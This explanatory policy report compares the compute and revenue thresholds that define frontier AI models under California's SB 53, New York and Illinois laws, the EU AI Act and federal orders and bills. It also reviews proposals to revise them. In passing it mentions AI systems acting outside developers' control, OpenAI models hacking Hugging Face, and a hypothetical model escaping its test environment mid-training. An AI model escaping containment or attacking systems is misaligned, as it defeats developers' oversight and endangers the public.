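A regulator could also pick out individual models. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold by default but lets the regulator consider other criteria, including benchmark results, the size of the data set and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below the threshold. This is the most flexible of the alternatives, and the only one that could let a regulator respond to a danger nobody foresaw when the law was written.

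Flexibility makes the law harder to predict. A startup can compare its training plans with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it can't be sure how an official will classify its model next year. The regulator also needs staff who understand the technology, and legislators may fear that it will keep expanding its own authority. Arnold and Bernardo propose limiting these problems by writing the purpose and outer limits of the power into the statute and holding reviews on a fixed schedule.

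California's lawmakers dropped a milder form of this when they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and had the Department of Technology give advice instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a federal version of the law would need an agency that could change which models and developers the law covers, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. The group thinks the need is less pressing in California, where the Legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could update the definitions itself.

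## How do California's lines compare with those in other laws?

Like California, New York and Illinois set thresholds of more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue. The European Union uses a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. US federal law has no binding threshold of either kind for AI developers, though a bill in Congress would create one.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Who can change the thresholds | In force |
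|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Legislature | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | The same | Legislature | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The same | Legislature | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | European Commission, unless the EU's Parliament or Council objects | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
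| Executive Order 14110 (federal) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for some biology models | None | Secretary of Commerce | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| June 2026 executive order (federal, voluntary) | None; uses a classified test of cyber abilities | None | Director of the National Security Agency | June 2, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10^26 | Duties vary with the developer's size | Commerce Department, by rule | Not in force |

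### The earlier federal use of 10^26

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the number.

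The states did not copy two other thresholds in the order. One applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and was only 10^23 operations. It partly addressed the worry in Newsom's veto message about small, specialised models, although it would not have covered the 2022 drug-design system, which worked with chemicals. The other applied to computing clusters and was set at a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

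### Small differences between the state laws

Most companies will be in the same tier in California, New York and Illinois. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dropped its earlier cost tests and now repeats California's definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer almost word for word. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, also follows them closely. But the laws' wording differs in a few places that could change how a company is classified.

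New York and Illinois both define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", as SB 1047 did. Both states can therefore treat two subsidiaries that split a training run as a single frontier developer, but it is less certain that California can.

The same definitions refer to "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that they exclude public universities. New York, unlike California and Illinois, also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. A private university in New York with $6 billion in revenue could therefore train a frontier model for research without any duties under New York's law.

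Illinois also changed the definition of a frontier developer. California and New York cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. This affects three kinds of company:

- A company that trained a frontier model years ago and now trains only small ones is still a frontier developer in California and New York. In Illinois it could argue that it no longer "trains" one. That reading would also end its duty to report incidents involving a frontier model that the public still uses, so a court might well reject it.
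- A company in the first week of a run planned to reach 2 × 10^26 operations is clearly covered in California because of what it intends. Illinois probably covers it too, since "initiates" would otherwise add little, but the law doesn't mention intention.
- A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has slightly less protection in Illinois, because the law doesn't state as plainly that the company itself must have used the computing power. The narrow reading still seems better there, for much the same reasons as in California.

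New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it doesn't cover a Texas laboratory that uses its model only in Texas. California's definitions contain no such limit, though courts would probably infer one. The difference matters little in practice for any company with a public product. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that each state's law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users there.

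No agency in the three states can change the thresholds, though annual reports in New York (from 2028) and Illinois (from 2029) may recommend amendments. New York's new AI office, part of its Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the law. It probably couldn't replace 10^26 with another number, but it could explain how to count operations or which income counts as revenue. Those rules would not bind California, but they would be the first official American answers to these questions, which SB 53's nearly identical wording also leaves open.

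### The EU's threshold is only a presumption

In the three states, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and is subject to heavier duties, if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them.

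A developer can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52 by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the heavier duties apply. A company whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train but scored far below the leading models on standard tests would have a reasonable case. Pointing out that other models used ten times as much compute would not be enough, since developers have advanced the frontier with relatively small training runs. California has no equivalent procedure, even for a mediocre model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

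The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computing used for training
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
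- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, performs nearly as well as the leading models and has 30,000 such users. The Commission could designate it, but the number of users alone would not require it to. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months.

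Because the EU has no revenue test, it classifies a startup with no sales the same way as a company with $100 billion in revenue if they release the same model. The EU's lower compute threshold also covers many more models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington research institute, cites Epoch AI data from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On this count, the EU's presumption applies to about six times as many models as the states' threshold, though the exact numbers are doubtful because one of the three, GPT-4.5, may be below 10^26.

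The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. It is meant to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the figure out of date. The EU can therefore correct its threshold by changing the number or by treating a particular model as an exception, while California would have to pass a new law to do either.

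### Federal policy in late 2026

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by how good it is at cyber tasks, not by compute or revenue. It tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring this ability and to set the level at which a model is covered. The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

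This is the kind of capability test that critics of compute thresholds have proposed, but it covers only one type of danger. It could identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which SB 53 would miss, but not a model that is dangerous only in biology. Its result is also much harder for a company to predict than an operation count, because the company has to ask the government whether its model meets a classified standard. That uncertainty matters less while participation is voluntary.

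The government has also acted against particular models without relying on any threshold. CSIS reports that on June 12, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill defines frontier models by the same threshold as California's law, more than 10^26 operations, but lets the Commerce Department adjust the definitions by rule. Larger developers would have more duties. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

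An earlier draft from two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would override them too. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and that the negotiators had not published any text. Without a definition of "most advanced capabilities", we can't tell which companies it would cover.

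### One developer under every regime

Suppose a company's largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and the company and its affiliates had combined revenue of $2 billion last year. The company has no plans for a larger training run and sells access to the model in the United States and Europe. Suppose instead that the model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the combined revenue was $100 million.

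| Regime | 5 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations, $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| California | No duties | Basic duties |
| New York, from 2027 | No duties | Basic duties, no registration |
| Illinois, from 2027 | No duties | Basic duties, no registration |
| EU | Heavier duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Heavier duties, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | No report, unless trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government |
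| June 2026 order | Depends on the cyber test; voluntary | Depends on the cyber test; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Not covered at the bill's initial threshold | Covered, with duties that depend on its size |

The first company shows the largest gap between American and European law. It has high revenue, and its model's training compute is five times the EU's threshold, yet it has no duties in any of the three states. Its revenue would matter there only if it more than doubled its training compute, and it would then go straight from no duties to the full set.

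The second company has basic duties in all three states, but some summaries imply that it has none. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers have at least $500 million in revenue, and McDermott says the Illinois law applies to large frontier developers. Both statutes also put duties on frontier developers below that revenue threshold.

### Is $500 million now a common US standard?

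California's revenue threshold is standard among the states that have passed such laws, but it is not a national standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's revenue threshold as identical to California's, and Illinois uses the same amount, affiliate rule and calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model among the states. A company can therefore do one revenue calculation each January and use it in all three states.

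Other states could still set different thresholds. CSIS reports that a Massachusetts bill uses California's, while a Michigan bill bases coverage on spending. The Michigan bill would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous 12 months. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could meet that test. Congress could also replace the state thresholds.

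Although the three laws share the same number, none of them defines "gross revenues" or "control", so courts in different states could disagree about whether interest counts as revenue or whether a 40% shareholder is an affiliate.

New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers on its register, and a late version of the Illinois bill has the same requirement. A company's absence from New York's list won't prove that it is below the thresholds, partly because the specific penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register, though New York can impose other penalties.

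## How can the definitions change, and what has the yearly review produced?

Only the Legislature can change SB 53's thresholds, by passing a bill. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to advise legislators every year on whether to change them. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, and there was no sign of it in early December 2026. By then, California's politicians were discussing much larger changes to the Act than this review was designed to consider.

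### What the department must review

The department must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how" to update three definitions to reflect current technology, research and widely accepted standards. It may recommend no change. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the section, which gives each definition its own aim. The table lists each definition's aim and its main weakness in late 2026.

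| Definition | It should apply to | Main weakness now |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development | Leaves out leading models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations |
| Frontier developer | Developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" | Keeps a company that trained one frontier model and then fell behind |
| Large frontier developer | Well-resourced frontier developers | Leaves out a laboratory with billions in funding and few sales |

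The department can recommend changes beyond new threshold values. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that more efficient training might reduce the computing needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. It therefore read the section as allowing definitions based on what models can do. The governor's working group had similarly advised lawmakers to make sure they could replace a metric, not just adjust its value.

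The review doesn't cover several other important definitions, including "foundation model", "affiliate" and "catastrophic risk". The department could suggest a lower compute threshold for chatbots, for example, but its task doesn't extend to specialised systems such as the one that designed toxic chemicals, because a frontier model must be a foundation model. It can mention such problems in its report, but the law doesn't require it to.

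None of the three aims mentions danger, but the July 2025 draft of SB 53 addressed it in a separate provision. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage it. The final Act has no such duty, so no agency has to tell legislators when these developers need regulating.

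### The five considerations

The department must take five factors into account, but only one can determine its recommendation. That factor is similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance and regulations. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department's recommendation must align with it as far as the Act's purposes allow. This instruction seems to be a late addition, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 summary of the list does not include it.

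No federal law or regulation contains such a definition yet. The June 2026 executive order has its own definition, but the order is probably not a "law or regulation," so the department only has to consider it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a threshold of 10^26 operations and the Commerce Department later raised the threshold to 10^27, California's department would have to recommend the same change, unless it concluded that a threshold no known model reaches would defeat the purposes of SB 53.

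The list doesn't mention other states' laws, even though New York and Illinois use California's thresholds. The department can still treat those laws as recent developments. It has a practical reason to do so, because if the thresholds differed, companies would have to check their status separately in each state.

The department must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It doesn't have to follow that input.

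The remaining considerations closely match the working group's three practical criteria. The department must consider whether a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, that the Act will apply to it, how complicated that judgement is, and whether anyone besides the developer can check it. The section qualifies early and simple answers with "if possible", so the department could still recommend a test that gives its answer later, such as a test of a model's capabilities, which a developer can't complete until the model exists.

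These practical considerations can conflict with the aim of following the frontier. Suppose the Legislature defined a frontier model as any foundation model trained with at least a fifth as much computing as the largest so far. If the largest was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise without a yearly review as the largest runs grew. But if one company secretly finished a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would jump to 4 × 10^26 without its competitors knowing. Companies can look up a fixed threshold, although it goes out of date.

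### Advice instead of regulation

The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which doesn't have to vote on them or reply. The department's usual work, according to the committee, is approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects, so defining frontier AI is an unusual job for it.

The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General change the thresholds by redefining "large developer" in regulations from January 1, 2027. The bill's own definition would have applied unless the Attorney General replaced it. The Attorney General could have updated the definition every year, considering much the same factors as the department now does, but could not have extended it to less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, without a new law.

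According to the committee, lawmakers removed this power in response to opponents' concerns. The similar power in SB 1047 covered only the compute threshold and required approval from the bill's Board of Frontier Models.

The main argument for changing the definitions by regulation is that it could be faster than passing a bill. California agencies normally have to allow at least 45 days for public comment on a new rule, so an Attorney General who proposed a change in February 2027 might have had it in force by the autumn. If the governor signs an ordinary bill in September 2027, it takes effect on January 1, 2028.

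The Legislature can move faster than that by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs the votes of 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. SB 53 passed with 59 votes in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate. The governor signed it less than 12 weeks after Wiener rewrote it in July 2025.

The argument against changing the definitions by regulation is about who should decide which companies the law covers. Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have both set the definition and sued companies that broke the law. An official in that position might be tempted to widen the definition to reach a particular company. The Attorney General and legislators are both elected, but 120 legislators voting in public are harder for one company to capture or one official to dominate.

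But a fast bill isn't necessarily more open than a regulation. When the Assembly's privacy committee heard the heavily amended SB 53 again in September 2025, it allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each, according to the CalMatters transcript. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position. A regulation's 45-day comment period would have given critics of the new thresholds more time to explain their objections.

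The bigger weakness of the present system is that the definitions may not change at all, because a recommendation from the department needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could also have left the definition unchanged, but wouldn't have needed anyone else's approval to change it. One compromise would let an agency move the compute threshold within limits set by the Legislature, such as 10^25 and 10^27, and keep the revenue threshold in the statute. Legislators would still make the main choice about which companies to burden, and a technical correction wouldn't have to compete with hundreds of other bills.

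### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected comments through a form on its website, with a section for each of the three definitions and one for anything else. Anyone could respond, either as an individual or for an organisation. The department said it would consider only comments submitted through the form before June 1, 2026. It also offered information sessions, which covered only how to submit comments.

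The department's notice allows it to publish every response under the name of the person or organisation that sent it, but it is unclear whether it has published any. The department also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, and operation counts are among the figures developers guard most closely. A company that wanted to show that its best model took only 4 × 10^25 operations would have had to reveal this to its competitors too. Section 22757.14 doesn't let the department demand such figures, so it probably has to rely on much the same outside estimates as everyone else.

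The deadline also meant that people who used the form couldn't comment on several relevant events. The White House issued its executive order on June 2, the day after the form closed. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in late July, the same month that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in Congress. Anthropic didn't reveal until December that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The department can still consider these events, because it must assess recent evidence.

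Most public statements about what companies want from the Act concern its duties more than its thresholds. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". Constantin reported that OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed.

OpenAI's request to cover models still in training or evaluation might require a new definition of a frontier model. The current definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and the unfinished model escapes its test environment after 6 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer, because that definition counts planned training, but the model isn't yet a frontier model, so the company might not have to report the escape even if someone got hurt. The department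 could recommend extending the definition of a frontier model to any model that a developer intends to train past the threshold.

The review could also settle whether a developer's duties extend to models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. In their September 2025 letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked lawmakers to make clear that they don't. The department could recommend this clarification and another specifying whose operations count when one company builds on another's model. Both would do well on simplicity and early determination, and neither would require agreement on a new numerical threshold.

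As of August 2026, California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing date for the first report. It lists a new deadline every January, with no end date. Section 22757.14 sets no penalty if the department is late.

### Would 10^27 be a better threshold?

The yearly review could recommend raising the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^27 operations, to keep up with growing training runs. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about half that amount. Unless a company has secretly trained or started training a model above the new threshold, no company would then be a frontier developer. Companies could stop publishing frameworks and reporting incidents under the Act, and their safety staff would lose the Act's whistleblower protections.

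Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring it in line with the EU's. The hardware figures in the table assume H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Consideration | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds elsewhere | 100 times the EU's and 10 times the FRONTIER Act's | The same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's |
| Stakeholder input | Conflicts with OpenAI's public request for a stronger law | Fits that request better, but smaller developers would probably object |
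| Early determination | As early as now | As early as now |
| Simplicity | Few developers are near the threshold, so few need an exact count | More developers are near it |
| Outside verifiability | Easier, because a five-month run needs about 200,000 chips | Harder, because a five-month run needs about 2,000 chips |

The three practical considerations are useful for choosing between kinds of test, such as compute and training cost, but they help little in deciding where to set the number. The higher threshold does at least as well as the lower one on all three, but it is simple mainly because it would cover almost nobody, and it fails the aim of applying to models at the frontier. A threshold of 10^30 would look even better in the last two rows.

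At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion and a run of 10^25 about $14 million. The lower threshold would therefore cover many companies that are neither rich nor near the frontier, although most of the poorer ones would have only the basic duties. It would also cover older models such as Mistral Large 2, which is now well behind the leading models.

A better recommendation might keep the 10^26 threshold and add the leading developers' other important models. For example, "frontier model" could also include any foundation model that performs at least as well as the best frontier model its developer has already released. This would cover an efficient new model from a company that had already passed 10^26 operations, without bringing in any new companies. The Act defines a frontier developer by its frontier models, so the new wording would have to avoid making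 the two definitions circular. Comparing models is also harder than counting operations, since a model can be better at programming and worse at biology. But developers already run these comparisons before a release, and outsiders can repeat them afterwards.

### Proposals that go further than the review

Much larger changes are coming from elsewhere in the state government. In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in response to several incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, evidently SB 1047, the "tougher law" in the article's headline.

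In the order, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, SB 813, which deals with independent organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405, which deals with a register of AI auditors. Newsom can't change SB 53's thresholds by executive order, because they are in a statute.

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on SB 53's results on October 27. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a comprehensive package of bills when the Legislature returned. Her committee added the revenue test in 2025, so it would be a natural place to revise that test. Leathley also reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same month as the hearing, saying that courts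 should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

Two reports followed in November. The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and others wrote with Scott Singer as lead writer, on November 10. *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws, and warns that acting too early could entrench policies that don't work. According to its summary, early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It says the state should build up independent testing, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that improve themselves. The summary doesn't propose a new threshold, but these tasks are relevant to choosing one. If the Act exists partly to produce evidence, leaving out many of the leading models is a more serious fault than including a few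 uninformative ones.

The Government Operations Agency, which the Department of Technology belongs to, released its recommendations on November 18. They came out of the September order and are separate from the department's yearly report. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists several proposals:

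- baseline standards that the state sets and "all AI companies must follow"
- independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and release
- wider incident reporting, and plans for shutting down models
- a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 lets each large developer decide what its framework requires.

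The announcement's list gives no compute or revenue figure, so its effect on the thresholds depends on what "all" means. Taken literally, it would mean that the compute test no longer decides who has any duties. The company from the earlier comparison, with a model of 5 × 10^25 operations and $2 billion in revenue, has no duties in California now but would have to meet the baseline standards. A startup that trains a small model to sort invoices might also have to meet them, unless the new law defined an "AI company" more narrowly.

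On a narrower reading, every developer SB 53 already covers would have to meet the same standards. The compute test would stay, but smaller frontier developers, which don't currently need a framework, would have to follow the state's rules along with Google and OpenAI. On either reading, the revenue test would matter less because low revenue would no longer exempt a company from safety standards.

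The most demanding proposals will probably still apply only above some threshold. The announcement refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) says the shutdown power is for cases where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to contain a dangerous system. Testing every small model at every stage of training would also require far more auditors than the risk could justify. Legislators could reasonably set light standards for everyone and require outside testing only for frontier models, but they would then need a definition of a frontier model that included the most capable ones. Using 10^26 operations as the cutoff for testing would be a bigger mistake than using it for disclosure, because a model just below it would be exempt from both.

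### The prospects for 2027

Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor supports new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said. He didn't commit to particular thresholds in the remarks it quotes. Some supporters wanted Newsom to act before he leaves. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged him to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers.

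California will probably amend SB 53 in 2027 or pass a new law alongside it, because the governor-elect and the chair of the main Assembly committee have both promised legislation. Legislators seem more likely to change developers' duties than either threshold. The incidents that alarmed politicians concerned testing, containment and reporting, and keeping the thresholds at 10^26 and $500 million would preserve the match with New York and Illinois. The compute threshold is more likely to change than the revenue threshold, because Anthropic's disclosure gives legislators a concrete example of what it misses.

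When new definitions would take effect depends on how they are passed. Laws passed in a special session take effect on the 91st day after the session ends, and an urgency bill could apply within days of passing. An ordinary bill would leave the present definitions in force throughout 2027, so developers should still calculate their combined 2026 revenue at year's end.
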